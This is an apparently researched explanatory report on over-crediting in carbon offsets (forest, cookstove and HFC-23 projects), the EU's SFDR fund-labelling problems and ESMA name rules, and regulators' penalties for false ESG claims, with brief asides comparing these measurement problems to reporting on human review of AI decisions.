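The estimates behind the 94% figure came from synthetic controls, which combine unprotected areas into a stand-in for the protected forest. The preprint that the reporters used, *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023), applies the method to projects in Peru, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania, Zambia and Cambodia.

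For each project, the researchers placed 1,000 circles at random across the country and looked for those that resembled the project in features such as slope, tree cover and distance to towns. They also required past deforestation in a circle to be similar to that in a 10-kilometre belt around the project. An algorithm then picked a few circles and gave each a weight, so that the blend reproduced the project area's history as closely as possible. Suppose that the best blend is 60% of circle A and 40% of circle B. If A loses 0.4% of its forest a year after the project starts, and B loses 0.65%, the estimated counterfactual is

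*0.6 × 0.4% + 0.4 × 0.65% = 0.5% a year*.

If the project lost 0.3%, it prevented a loss of 0.2% a year.

The circles improve on a forecast because they are observed over the same years as the project. If beef prices collapse and farmers everywhere stop clearing land, the circles lose less forest too, and the estimated counterfactual falls. A baseline set ten years earlier wouldn't change, so the project would earn credits for forest saved by the fall in beef prices. To guard against bad matches, West and colleagues checked whether each blend tracked the project's actual forest in the years just before it began, and dropped sites where it didn't.

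In the final version of their study, published in *Science* in August 2023, West and colleagues found that most of 26 project sites had not significantly reduced deforestation. Eight showed some evidence of a reduction, a result that Verra's *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* quotes and disputes. Sven Wunder, a co-author of the study, wrote in an article for the forestry research organisation CIFOR that only 5.4 million (6.1%) of the 89 million credits that developers had expected were likely to represent real reductions. Projects often issue fewer credits than they predict, so the real share of issued credits may have been somewhat higher.

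West and colleagues suggest three reasons for the inflated baselines, though they can't tell how much each contributed. Developers may have honestly projected an alarming past trend into the future, been stuck with an old baseline after conditions changed, or inflated baselines to sell more credits. Wunder adds that many projects chose forests "high and far" from roads, markets and people. These forests were cheap to protect because hardly anyone was going to cut them down.

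Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*, used synthetic controls on a larger sample of 52 projects in 12 countries, which they divided into 66 units. According to iDiv, a German biodiversity research centre where one of the researchers works, 32% of the units lost significantly less forest than their controls, while 17% lost more. Most projects in Colombia had claimed a deforestation threat more than ten times the researchers' estimate. For the 48 projects with public credit data, evidence of avoided deforestation supported only 13.2% of tradable credits. By the end of 2022, companies and individuals had used 127 million credits from these projects to offset emissions, more than three times the 35 million that the researchers considered real.

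Synthetic controls have weaknesses of their own, and Verra's critique of the Science paper sets out several. West's team had compared some projects on Colombia's Pacific coast with circular areas in the Amazon and the Andes. Two projects had only one control area each. The matching relied on physical features and ignored farming practices and forest type. Verra also argued that because a new project must be fully forested, it and its surroundings will have had little recent clearing, so matching on past clearing will select places that were never in danger. Finally, researchers make many choices when they build a control, and could pick the ones that give the result they want.

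Some of this is hard to answer from a single study. Researchers' choices are less worrying than developers', since researchers don't earn money for each tonne they find missing, but those choices could still be wrong. The obvious test is whether other teams get similar answers using different methods.

### Why the same projects have two ratios

*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six evaluations of 44 projects, nearly half of the REDD+ projects that had produced credits by 2020. The evaluations used three sources of forest data and several ways of choosing controls. One of the six evaluations was the Cambridge study that Verra had called mostly reliable. The synthesis isn't entirely independent of the earlier work, because West and the Cambridge study's lead author are among its co-authors.

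Of the 44 projects, 36 had reduced deforestation, although the reduction was statistically significant in only 12. The other eight lost more forest than their controls, and the difference was statistically significant for one of them. These results support Verra's view that most projects did some good, but they also confirm the over-crediting, which was statistically significant for 32 projects. Three projects, two in Madagascar and one in Peru, had claimed less than they achieved.

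The researchers report two over-crediting ratios for the same projects, 4.1 and 10.7. Both compare hectares of forest saved, not tonnes of carbon. An invented example with four projects shows how the two ratios can differ.

| Project | Certified saving (hectares a year) | Independent estimate (hectares a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| B | 300 | 100 | 3 |
| C | 2,000 | 200 | 10 |
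| D | 600 | −50 | Undefined |
| **Total** | **3,000** | **300** | **10** |

The mean ratio averages the ratios of projects A, B and C, which gives 5. It weights small project B as heavily as huge project C, and it leaves out D because a ratio makes no sense for a project that lost more forest than its control. The aggregate ratio divides the total claim by the total saving, which gives 10. It gives large projects more weight and includes D, whose extra forest loss reduces the total saving.

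In the real data, a few very large projects had especially inflated claims. When Swinfield and colleagues removed the nine biggest issuers, the aggregate ratio fell from 10.7 to about 4.0. The mean of 4.1 is therefore a better guide for someone who picks a project at random, provided the project did some good. The aggregate of 10.7 is the one that matters for the climate, because it covers all the credits. It is also less certain (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5) because it depends heavily on a few projects.

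The same choice will come up in any summary of how well humans oversee AI. If a hundred small systems have careful reviewers and one enormous system has none, an average across systems will show good oversight even though most decisions may not have been carefully reviewed.

### Were the maps to blame?

Some people in the industry explained the gap differently. Researchers mostly use global or regional forest maps made from satellite images, while developers map each area themselves. If the researchers' maps missed a lot of deforestation, they would underestimate how much forest the control areas had lost, and so how much the project areas would have lost without the projects. Accurate claims would then look inflated.

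Swinfield's team tested this in 36 projects by measuring the same forest over the project period with both kinds of map. An EU satellite map used in several of the evaluations showed a median loss of 0.26% a year, compared with 0.17% on the developers' own maps. With a looser definition of forest, the two were about equal. Neither result supports the objection. The team couldn't repeat the test in the reference areas, because project documents don't report how much forest those areas lost according to the developers' maps.

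It then looked at where the reference areas were. Developers are supposed to choose places that face similar pressures to the project, but one of the four methods in use did not define similarity. For a project in Peru, the reference area was beside the protected forest but much easier to reach, with an average travel time of 13.8 hours against 25.5. It was 78% forested at the start, compared with 95% for the project. Across the 17 projects with usable maps, reference areas also tended to be more accessible and less forested. Past deforestation rates were not significantly different, so an auditor who compared only those rates would not have noticed the mismatch.

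During the periods compared, the median reference area lost 0.69% of its forest a year and the median matched control lost 0.41%. The difference was not statistically significant with so few projects, but a difference in this direction would inflate credits.

To see how much each cause contributed, the researchers started with their own estimate for these 17 projects and replaced its components one at a time with the developers' versions.

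| Change to the calculation | Median avoided deforestation after the change (% a year) | Share of the total gap |
|---|---|---|
| Independent estimate, no change | 0.18 | |
| Use the developer's map inside the project | 0.20 | +2% |
| Use the developer's reference area as the control | 0.64 | +57% |
| Adjust that area to the developer's kind of map | 0.35 | −37% |
| Use the developer's forecast, as certified | 0.95 | +78% |

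The negative share comes from developers' maps, which appear to show less deforestation and so should have lowered their baselines and credits. This step is an inference, because the researchers had to assume that the maps differed by the same proportion in reference areas as in projects. Without this step, forecasting would account for about 40% of the gap instead of 78%. The sample is small, and most of the individual steps were not statistically significant. There is good evidence that reference areas and forecasts both mattered, but it doesn't establish which mattered more.

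Developers had considerable freedom in how they forecast. Depending on the method, they could extend a straight line, fit a curve, use a historical average or run a simulation, and they could also choose among methods. Swinfield and colleagues found that most projects could have used an approved alternative that gave a more believable answer. For four projects they checked, the VM0006 method gave results not significantly different from the independent estimates. Every choice may have been permissible, and the auditors the developers had hired could approve each one.

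Verra was concerned that the controls were never in danger. The later evaluations matched projects and controls on factors including travel time and surrounding forest cover, but they may still have missed something. Swinfield and colleagues admit that they had no good data on the value of land. As a substitute, they used travel time to a healthcare facility in 2019, although most projects had begun by then and travel time to a clinic can differ from travel time to a sawmill. One of the six evaluations calculated that a missing factor would need several times the effect of the strongest factor already in the analysis to overturn the result. The over-crediting is therefore probably real, although the exact ratio for any one project remains uncertain.

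### Stoves that people may not use

Besides running forest projects, a developer can hand out efficient cookstoves, which burn less wood than an open fire, and sell credits for the emissions avoided. To calculate the reduction, the developer multiplies the number of stoves by the share in use, the wood each one saves, and the share of that wood that would not have grown back. The baseline is how the household would have cooked without the new stove.

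The calculation is weak because the developer often learns about stove use by asking people. A family may politely tell the company that gave it a stove that it uses the stove every day, and not mention that it still cooks beans over the old fire, so the figure can be too high without anyone lying. The inputs are multiplied together, so modest exaggerations compound. Probst and colleagues estimate that only 11% of cookstove credits were real, which means about nine credits were issued for each tonne saved. Overstating three of the inputs by a factor of 2.1 each would be enough to produce that ratio.

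In at least one case, the authorities alleged fraud. They accused C-Quest Capital, a cookstove developer in Washington, of falsifying survey data to obtain credits. Bracewell's *CFTC DOJ and SEC Announce Landmark Prosecutions Alleging Fraud* (2025) reports that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US markets regulator, settled its charges against CQC Impact Investors, the C-Quest company in the case, and its former chief operating officer, Jason Steele. The commission also sued the founder and former chief executive, Kenneth Newcombe. Verra investigated separately and cancelled five million of the company's credits, as Keating reported in *Verra cancels five million 'overissued' cookstove credits listed by C-Quest Capital*.

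Verra had taken a different position on inflated forest credits. In 2023 its spokesman told SourceMaterial that it would be impossible to rescind old credits if the issuers had followed the rules of the time, and that buyers should decide what such credits were worth. The developer's compliance does not help a buyer whose credit represents a tonne that was never saved. But a registry can more easily defend a cancellation when somebody has broken a rule, so credits with errors that the rules allowed tend to stay in circulation.

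### Waste made to be destroyed

Some carbon credits come from chemical plants that capture and destroy HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas given off as waste when they make the refrigerant HCFC-22. Meters can measure the destruction accurately, which makes these credits sound more reliable than those from forests or stoves.

A plant that earns credits for destroying HFC-23, a waste gas, also controls how much of the gas it makes. If the credits for destroying a tonne are worth more than it costs to produce and burn that tonne, the plant can make money by producing extra waste. An auditor will find that the equipment works and the meter is right, even though the extra gas would never have existed without the credits. It is therefore useful to compare the plant's waste with what it produced before it could earn credits. Probst and colleagues, who accept comparisons of this kind, estimate that 68%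 of HFC-23 credits were real. Their estimate doesn't show how much of the other 32% came from deliberate overproduction.

A company that advertised how many AI errors its reviewers caught would have a similar incentive problem, because a worse AI system would give the reviewers more errors to catch.

The HFC-23 figure is the best among the six project types that Probst and colleagues assessed. They found 14 studies that compared projects with a credible alternative. These studies covered 2,346 projects and almost a billion tonnes of credits, about a fifth of all credits issued up to then.

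| Project type | Estimated share of credits that were real | Credits per real tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction of HFC-23 | 68% | 1.5 |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% | 4 |
| Destruction of SF6, another industrial gas | 16% | 6 |
| Cookstoves | 11% | 9 |
| Wind power | No statistically significant reduction | |
| Improved forest management | No statistically significant reduction | |
| **All six types** | **Under 16%** | **More than 6** |

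Wind turbines produce clean electricity, but selling credits for them doesn't reduce emissions any further if investors would have built them anyway for the income from that electricity. Credits for improved forest management, such as logging less or waiting longer between harvests, are vulnerable to adverse selection. If the baseline assumes typical logging, the owners with the most to gain from joining are those who already planned to log less. They can collect credits without changing anything, so the scheme fills up with them even if everyone reports accurately.

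The estimate for forests is higher than the 6.1% and 13.2% in the two Science papers, partly because the studies cover different projects and count credits differently. All the estimates are far below 100%, but they can't be generalized to every type of credit because the search found no suitable studies of some large categories, including waste management and most industrial projects.

### What Verra's new forest method changes

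On 27 November 2023, ten months after the investigation, Verra published VM0048, a new method for REDD+ projects, according to Third World Network. The method makes Verra responsible for setting baselines. Verra was already working on a single method when the investigation came out, so the investigation doesn't fully explain the change.

VM0048 starts from the average annual deforestation across a whole jurisdiction, such as a province, over the previous five or six years. Data providers with no direct financial stake in the number of credits do the analysis. Developers can therefore no longer choose a convenient reference area. Swinfield and colleagues regard both changes as substantial improvements. If their breakdown is roughly right, using a jurisdiction-wide average removes one of the two main causes of over-crediting.

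The other cause partly remains, because the new baseline is also a forecast. Suppose a province lost 1% of its forest a year during the reference period, and a new government then halves deforestation everywhere. Until the baseline is updated, projects in the province can sell credits for reductions the government achieved. Forecasts of this kind have been off by as much as 100% in places with no projects. Such errors would roughly cancel out if provinces joined at random, but those that expect deforestation to fall have the most reason to join. Some might allow more clearing beforehand to raise their average. VM0048 also divides the jurisdiction's baseline among individual projects using a model of where clearing is likely, and modelling was one of the earlier problems.

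Swinfield and colleagues would go further and issue credits only after comparing each project with similar unprotected forest over the same years. Verra has already accepted synthetic controls for some improved forest management projects, although it argued in 2023 that they didn't suit REDD+ because good matches are too hard to find. Developers also couldn't predict how many credits they would earn, which would make it harder to raise money at the start. Buyers could manage the remaining uncertainty by buying from several projects or counting each credit as less than a full tonne.

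Some researchers think improving baselines isn't worth the effort. A review of 25 years of evidence, summarised in the Smith School of Enterprise and the Environment's *Carbon offsets have failed for 25 years* (2025), recommends phasing out most credits except those for permanent removal of carbon dioxide, and paying for forest protection without letting buyers use it to offset their own emissions. Members of Swinfield's team disagree about how essential carbon markets are, but the team concludes that accurate accounting would leave projects with far fewer credits to sell, and that each would have to cost more.

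## Sustainable fund labels in the EU and their mass downgrading

Carbon credits have detailed rules for counting tonnes. When the EU began to regulate sustainable funds, it required managers to disclose a great deal about them but set no rule for measuring how sustainable they were. Investors treated the disclosure categories as quality labels anyway, and in late 2022 managers withdrew hundreds of funds from the highest category within a few months.

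### Three articles about disclosure

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2088* (2019), known as the Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation (SFDR), has applied since March 2021. Three of its articles set out what managers must tell investors before they buy.

| Article | Funds it covers | What the manager must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | All funds | How sustainability risks enter into investment decisions, and how they may affect returns |
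| 8 | Funds that promote environmental or social characteristics | How the fund meets those characteristics |
| 9 | Funds with sustainable investment as their objective | What the objective is and how the fund attains it |

A "sustainability risk" in Article 6 is a risk to the fund's value, such as a flood at a factory it part-owns, not the damage the companies it invests in do to others. Funds that fall under neither Article 8 nor Article 9 are usually called Article 6 funds.

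Articles 8 and 9 impose duties to disclose information. Article 9 is headed *Transparency of sustainable investments in pre‐contractual disclosures*, and Article 8 sets no limit on investment in fossil fuels. A fund that promoted the appointment of women to boards could hold coal companies and still make Article 8 disclosures, as long as the companies were well governed.

### How the articles became labels

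Managers had to decide which article applied to each fund, so every fund ended up with a number, and a higher number came to look like a better grade. The research firm Morningstar collected the numbers from prospectuses and recorded them in its database as a fund type. The trade press began to call Article 8 funds "light green" and Article 9 funds "dark green", as Investment Officer does. Carmignac, a French fund manager, tells professional investors in its website glossary entry *Article 9* that the regulation "requires asset managers to classify funds into categories".

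Investors seemed to prefer funds with the higher label, Article 9. They withdrew a net €30.3 billion from Article 8 funds in the second quarter of 2022, while Article 9 funds took in €6 billion, according to Morningstar's quarterly review, *SFDR Article 8 and Article 9 Funds* (2022). In the third quarter, Morningstar found, Article 9 inflows more than doubled to €12.6 billion. But these totals can't separate the effect of the label from other differences between the two groups, such as what they invested in.

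The evidence for fund names is better. Earlier work by staff at ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, found that funds that added ESG terms to their names attracted more new money over the following quarters than other funds did (cited in ESMA, 2025). Managers may also spend more on marketing when they rename a fund, so the new name might not explain the whole difference. Still, managers evidently thought the terms helped, since the share of funds with ESG terms in their names rose from 5% in 2019 to 15% by mid-2024.

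The European Commission later reviewed the regulation and found that it had unintentionally acted as a flawed labelling system and increased the risk of mis-selling, according to ESG Post's *EU approves new greenwashing defences and triple-category system for sustainable finance*.

### One portfolio, three percentages

The label depended on the term "sustainable investment". According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Sustainable finance*, this means an investment in an economic activity that contributes to an environmental or social objective and meets certain conditions, mainly that it doesn't significantly harm other such objectives. The regulation doesn't set a minimum contribution or specify whether a manager should count a whole company or only the green part of its business.

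Suppose a fund invests 40% in a wind turbine maker, 30% in an engineering group that earns 30% of its revenue from green products, and 30% in a bank with no green revenue. All three companies have set climate targets. Three managers might count the portfolio's sustainable share as follows.

| Manager's rule | Calculation | Sustainable share |
|---|---|---|
| Count only the green part of each company's revenue | 40% + (0.3 × 30%) | 49% |
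| Count the whole company if at least 20% of its revenue is green | 40% + 30% | 70% |
| Count any company with a climate target | 40% + 30% + 30% | 100% |

Each manager could describe its method accurately and publish the result. Companies reporting the share of AI decisions "reviewed by a human" would have the same freedom if nobody defined "reviewed". One company might count every file an employee opened, while another might count only those where the employee checked the evidence.

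### The downgrades of 2022 and 2023

In the summer of 2022, ESMA clarified an answer that the Commission had given a year earlier. Everything in an Article 9 fund had to be a sustainable investment, apart from cash and hedges against risks such as currency movements. Morningstar says this clarification triggered what it calls "the great reclassification". Managers also faced a deadline of 1 January 2023, when more detailed disclosure requirements took effect. A manager who counted 80% of a fund as sustainable now had to sell the other 20%, adopt a looser definition, or leave Article 9.

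Many funds moved from Article 9 to Article 8 in the second half of 2022. EFAMA, the fund industry's association, cites Morningstar's counts of 41 such moves in the third quarter and 307 in the fourth. The 307 funds held €175 billion, or 40% of all the assets in Article 9 funds, according to Morningstar's *SFDR Article 8 and Article 9 Funds* (2023). New money going into Article 9 funds fell to €5.1 billion in the fourth quarter, the lowest on record, partly because there were fewer such funds left to buy.

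Morningstar's figures are not entirely consistent. *ESG fund downgrade accelerates*, a news article on its British site, gives €170.1 billion for the fourth quarter and another €99 billion for January 2023. The two sums may overlap, because Morningstar later put the total at around 350 funds, which suggests that few more funds were downgraded in January.

The downgrades especially affected index funds, which copy a published list of shares or bonds. Kenway reports in *Passives’ Article 9 market share shrinks in Q4 shake-up* that their share of the Article 9 market fell. This is probably because an index fund's manager can't simply sell the companies that fail a test; the index provider has to remove them first.

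In April 2023 the Commission answered further questions and said there would be no minimum requirements for sustainable investments. The 100% rule stayed, but each manager could largely decide what counted towards it. Morningstar thought the downgrades were probably over and might even be reversed. There had been only about a dozen since its January review. Over the same period, managers moved more than 260 funds up from Article 6 to Article 8. Articles 8 and 9 together now covered a record 57% of the market, so having either label no longer distinguished a fund from most others.

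### Empty labels or a working correction?

Critics of the labels can point out that a fund could lose its Article 9 status without changing its investments. Investors had bought these funds as "dark green", but 40% of the category by value was downgraded to "light green", mostly within one quarter. There were signs of trouble earlier, in French funds' fossil fuel investments at the end of 2021. ESMA's 2025 study cites an analysis of those investments by Darpeix and Demartini, published by the French markets regulator in 2023. The analysis concluded that rules based on disclosure could allow a gap between what investors expected and what managers did.

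On the other reading, the managers had classified their funds in good faith under a vague rule and reclassified them when the rule became clearer. They moved quickly, and most weren't penalized, although authorities had begun to fine some managers for false sustainability claims. Morningstar's news article attributes the downgrades to regulatory changes and uncertainty about the definition. Investment Officer similarly reported that even after the downgrades, managers weren't sure whether their funds complied.

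The clarification achieved less than the second reading suggests. It settled how much of a fund had to be sustainable but not what "sustainable" meant. In the example above, both managers had the same portfolio, but the one who arrived at 49% would have had to leave Article 9, while the one who arrived at 100% could have stayed. A downgrade could therefore result from a strict manager as easily as from a weak fund, so the downgrades don't show that the funds were frauds. They do show that an investor could learn little about a fund's holdings from its article number, before or after the correction.

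### Fund names with numbers attached

ESMA took a different approach in its May 2024 guidelines on fund names, which attach conditions to the use of particular words. The guidelines aren't law, but managers and national regulators must make every effort to comply with them. Existing funds had until 21 May 2025 to comply.

| Words in the name | Minimum share of the fund | Companies the fund must exclude |
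|---|---|---|
| Transition, social or governance terms | 80% used to meet the fund's environmental or social aims | Those involved in controversial weapons or tobacco, or in breach of international standards of conduct |
| Environmental or impact terms, including "ESG" | The same 80% | The same, plus many fossil fuel companies |
| "Sustainable" and similar terms | The same 80%, and at least 50% in sustainable investments | The same, plus many fossil fuel companies |

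"Transition" funds must also show a clear and measurable path, and "impact" funds must show a positive and measurable effect. The fossil fuel exclusions cover companies that earn at least 1% of their revenue from coal, 10% from oil, 50% from gas, or 50% from generating electricity with high emissions.

Under the 50% requirement, as under the SFDR, managers choose what counts as a sustainable investment. Regulators in Sweden and Denmark set higher thresholds of 80% and 85%, according to Morningstar, but these also depend on managers' definitions. The fossil fuel exclusions are much easier to check because an outsider can compare a fund's holdings with companies' revenue from coal, although managers compile their own exclusion lists, which can differ.

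ESMA collected notices to shareholders from the 25 largest fund managers in the EU, covering 924 funds that had reacted to its guidelines on fund names. Of these, 600 changed their name and 530 changed their investment policy, and about a third of the renamed funds did both. Among the renamed funds, 61% dropped all ESG terms and another 21% moved to a term with weaker conditions, for example from "Sustainable" to "ESG". In a larger sample, the number of funds with ESG terms in their names fell from 4,000 in early 2024 to 3,300 in the third quarter of 2025, according to slides from ESMA (2026).

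ESMA then looked at the portfolios of 4,017 funds. Those that held any of the excluded fossil fuel companies were about 60% more likely to change their name than those that held none. Each additional percentage point of the portfolio in such companies raised the probability of a name change by about two percentage points. US-based managers were more likely than European ones to rename a fund, but only if it held excluded companies. ESMA suggests that American hostility to ESG investing may have made it less attractive to sell the shares and keep the name. Investors could therefore learn something about a fund's holdings from the loss of its name, which they could not do from an Article 9 downgrade.

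The guidelines' effect on funds' holdings is harder to establish. A new investment policy may not lead to any sales, since some managers had already been avoiding the excluded companies without saying so. Funds Europe reports that Morningstar found little effect on most portfolios. Only a few index funds, all of which had kept their names, changed what they held.

In ESMA's data, funds that kept their ESG terms cut their fossil fuel holdings by more than 40%, or about €5 billion, between April 2024 and May 2025. Funds that dropped the terms cut theirs by about €500 million. ESMA takes this as a sign that the guidelines encouraged the first group to become greener. But it acknowledges that some of the first group's fall came from investors taking money out of the funds, and that the trend seems to have begun before the final guidelines came out.

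Renaming had a larger effect on the figures. It alone reduced the fossil fuel holdings of funds with environmental or sustainability terms in their names from €17.4 billion to €5.9 billion, without requiring any fund to sell assets. That reduction was more than twice the €5 billion reduction in the funds that kept their terms. The averages in InfluenceMap's *EU Fund Names Shift After Implementation of Climate Criteria* need the same caution. The average share of a "Sustainable" fund invested in fossil fuel companies fell from 1.2% to 0.2% within a year, but this may be partly because funds that held more left the category. The average for "Transition" funds, to which the fossil fuel exclusions don't apply, rose from 1.5% to 2.0%.

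The guidelines therefore made fund names more accurate, as ESMA intended, and may have made some funds greener. But almost half of the funds that dropped all ESG terms replaced them with "Scored", "Screened", "Select", "Advanced" or "Committed". ESMA considers this a possible problem if the words are meant to hint at ESG features, such as the use of ESG ratings to choose holdings. A regulator that set a threshold for calling AI decisions "human-reviewed" should similarly expect some companies to switch to terms the threshold does not cover, such as "human-guided".

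### Categories to replace the articles

On 20 November 2025, the Commission proposed replacing the SFDR's articles with three voluntary product categories, each requiring at least 70% of the portfolio to support the relevant strategy, according to the law firm Proskauer's *SFDR 2.0*. Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on 19 November 2026. *Green finance reform* (2026), a statement from Renew Europe, the political group of Parliament's lead negotiator, says the old rules were "designed for transparency, but the market has used it as a sustainability label".

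*AB, finansal ürünlerde sürdürülebilirlik kurallarını sadeleştirecek*, a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, gives the main terms for three product categories. "Sustainable" products contribute to sustainability objectives, "transition" products invest in companies or projects on a credible path away from unsustainable activities, and "ESG basics" products take account of ESG criteria without meeting the conditions for the other two. All three must keep the 70% threshold and exclude harmful activities. Only products in a category may make ESG claims in their names and marketing. According to Renew Europe, a product that uses the disclosure tools without meeting the criteria will have to disclose that it does not meet them.

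The transition category was the most contested. In September, the sustainable investment association Eurosif (2026) objected that Parliament's draft could admit companies still expanding fossil fuel production if 20% of their capital spending went to activities on the EU's green list and they planned to cut emissions. The agreement keeps the 20% figure but requires the share to rise over time and the company to have a time-bound plan for cutting emissions in line with the Paris Agreement. Eurosif also complained that neither Parliament's draft nor the member states' required "sustainable" products to avoid significant harm to other objectives, as the old definition had.

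Parliament and the member states still have to formally approve the agreement. The new rules will apply two years after publication, so not before late 2028. Until then, managers can keep presenting a fund as Article 9 based on their own definition.

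## Penalties against asset managers for false sustainability claims

EU rules leave asset managers largely free to decide what counts as a sustainable investment, so it is hard to prove that a fund labelled sustainable isn't. Authorities in the United States, Germany and Australia have nevertheless penalised managers for false ESG claims without deciding what "sustainable" means. They compared what the managers had told clients they did with the managers' own records.

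### Comparing the statement with the records

Suppose a manager tells clients that its analysts complete an ESG questionnaire on every company before buying its shares. An investigator requests the questionnaires and purchase dates and finds that, of 200 purchases, 50 have no questionnaire and 30 have one that analysts completed after the purchase. The statement is false for those 80 purchases, regardless of how good the questionnaire is or how green the companies are.

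The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, brought its cases over false sustainability claims mainly under anti-fraud provisions that require only negligence, so it didn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive. A separate rule requires investment advisers to adopt and follow written procedures reasonably designed to prevent violations. The SEC can therefore penalise a manager for having no way to check whether its statements are true.

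An investigator could test the claim that "a human reviews every AI decision" in the same way, by checking the review logs, without first having to define good oversight. But the logs wouldn't show whether the reviews did any good.

### DWS

DWS, an asset manager majority-owned by Deutsche Bank, hired Desiree Fixler as its head of sustainability in August 2020. It fired her on 11 March 2021, the day before it released its 2020 annual report, which said DWS had "placed ESG at the heart of everything that we do". According to Fox Business' *Fired executive says Deutsche Bank’s DWS overstated sustainable-investing efforts*, Fixler had objected to parts of the draft, including the amount of assets it described as "ESG integrated", but said DWS never included her revisions. She believed DWS fired her for being too vocal.

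The disputed figure for ESG assets was €459 billion, more than half of everything DWS managed. InvestmentNews' *Deutsche Bank's DWS rejects claims it overstated ESG assets* reported that DWS put only €75.6 billion in a stricter category, "dedicated ESG". Fixler's lawyer wrote in a letter that only a few of the active portfolio managers applied and documented ESG integration. DWS replied, correctly, that it had always reported the two categories separately, but this didn't answer Fixler's complaint that the larger category meant little in practice.

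After the press reported her claims in August 2021, American and German authorities began looking into them. On 31 May 2022, about 50 officials raided the offices of DWS and Deutsche Bank, according to Hetzner (2022). Prosecutors said they had indications that DWS considered ESG factors in only a minority of investments, contrary to its funds' prospectuses. DWS replaced its chief executive, Asoka Wöhrmann, the following month. Fortune (2022) reported that he was not a suspect at the time, but prosecutors opened a formal investigation of him in July 2023, according to the trade magazine IPE. Prosecutors raided DWS again in 2024.

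The SEC finished its case first, in September 2023, when DWS's American subsidiary agreed to pay $19 million over its ESG statements. The $25 million in the headline of the SEC's *Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS to Pay $25 Million for Anti-Money Laundering Violations* (2023) includes $6 million for a separate case.

The SEC described DWS's conduct in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2023). In December 2019, DWS paid a trade magazine to publish an interview headed "When ESG is in your DNA". In it, a senior executive discussed the firm's in-house ESG rating tool and said that "every DWS investment team uses it" to make investment decisions. DWS's marketing reviewers had changed "every" to "most", but the interview was published without the change and nobody noticed. DWS had no formal process for checking whether its staff used the tool at all.

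DWS had also published a policy requiring analysts to consider ESG risks in their research. Some senior portfolio managers had never heard of the policy. In 2018 and 2019, the team responsible for it was one person in Frankfurt, who made occasional checks. In late 2020 a larger team checked a sample of that year's research notes and found that about 54% of the notes on shares and 21% on bonds mentioned ESG criteria. DWS left the policy on its website and didn't revise what it told prospective clients.

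The SEC's case was that senior managers at DWS "could not actually know" whether staff were following the policy the firm advertised. Some analysts may have considered ESG risks without writing anything down, but the SEC's case didn't depend on how many, so it didn't need to establish the number.

The Frankfurt prosecutors fined DWS €25 million on 2 April 2025 over advertising between mid-2020 and January 2023. They quoted vague claims, such as that DWS was a "leader" in ESG and that "ESG is an integral part of our DNA". They compared these claims with the state of the business and found that DWS was still in the middle of a "transformation process". The law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Historically high ESG-fine in Germany for 'greenwashing'* (2025) quotes their principle that public statements must not go beyond what a company can implement. DWS (2025) accepted the fine, which it said was for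 a negligent infringement, and admitted that its marketing had been "sometimes exuberant".

An authority can therefore show that a slogan is false, but doing so here took two raids and more than three years. The €459 billion figure remains largely untested. The SEC's order doesn't mention it, and the law firm Stradley Ronon notes that the order alleges no material misstatement in DWS's financial disclosures or fund prospectuses.

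### Goldman Sachs, BNY Mellon, Invesco and WisdomTree

Goldman Sachs' asset management arm paid a $4 million penalty in November 2022. Its sales material said that an ESG questionnaire informed "stock selection and portfolio construction", and included pictures of the questionnaire at a resolution too low to read. Its policy required analysts to complete one before buying a company's shares. According to the SEC's order on Goldman Sachs (2022), some staff thought the questionnaire was optional. One emerging markets fund started on 31 May 2018, and by 24 August analysts had completed questionnaires for 34 of its 79 positions. For another product, they didn't begin most of the questionnaires until January 2020.

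The SEC charged Goldman only with failing to adopt and follow procedures. It didn't say that the firm had chosen the companies badly. Goldman had researched them, though often by a different method.

BNY Mellon's case, settled for $1.5 million in May 2022, involved its fund adviser's statement to a prospective client that each security its analysts considered "must have an ESG quality review". An affiliate that chose the investments required reviews for its "Sustainable" funds, but not for six others, which held $5.3 billion. In one of those six, 67 of 185 investments had no review score when the fund bought them, or within the 30 days allowed for bonds, according to the SEC's order on BNY Mellon (2022). The adviser's compliance staff didn't know this until March 2020, so they couldn't have corrected the statement earlier.

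Invesco agreed to pay $17.5 million in November 2024 over its statements to clients that between 70% and 94% of its parent company's assets were "ESG integrated" (SEC, 2024). Index funds made up about a third of the assets, and many of the indexes had nothing to do with ESG. Without these funds, the highest claim would have been roughly 60%. Invesco had no written definition of "ESG integration". Senior staff in the group that ran the index funds had pointed out the problem, but nothing changed. Simpson Thacher's *Adviser Settles ESG Greenwashing Violations* (2025) also describes a possible motive. An internal analysis from 2019 had found that clients with at least $370 billion were "at risk" of leaving.

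WisdomTree said in its prospectuses that three ESG funds excluded companies involved in fossil fuels or tobacco "regardless of revenue measures". But the SEC's order on WisdomTree (2024) lists natural gas distributors and a railway that hauled coal among their holdings. WisdomTree had bought its supplier's data on Arctic drilling, thermal coal and oil sands, but not the data sets called "Shale Energy" and "Oil and Gas". When the supplier improved its tobacco research in 2020, the funds had to sell 35 positions. WisdomTree paid $4 million in October 2024.

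The SEC didn't need its own definition of a fossil fuel company, because WisdomTree had promised to exclude companies with any involvement in fossil fuels. A promise to exclude only companies with "significant" involvement would have been harder to disprove.

### Three cases in an Australian court

Australia's markets regulator, ASIC, took three investment firms to the Federal Court. It mostly compared the exclusions they had promised with what their funds held, as the SEC did in the WisdomTree case. Mercer had advertised pension options that excluded alcohol, gambling and carbon-intensive fossil fuels, but the options held companies in all three industries. The court ordered it to pay A$11.3 million in August 2024. Vanguard had said that it screened a bond fund against ESG criteria, but about three quarters of the fund by value was unscreened. The court ordered it to pay A$12.9 million in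 September 2024.

Mercer and Vanguard admitted their breaches, but the pension fund Active Super went to trial. It had said it avoided investments including gambling, coal mining and oil sands. At trial, it argued that some of the disputed holdings were indirect, through pooled funds. The judge didn't accept that an ordinary member would distinguish between direct and indirect holdings. In March 2025, the court ordered Active Super to pay a penalty of A$10.5 million.

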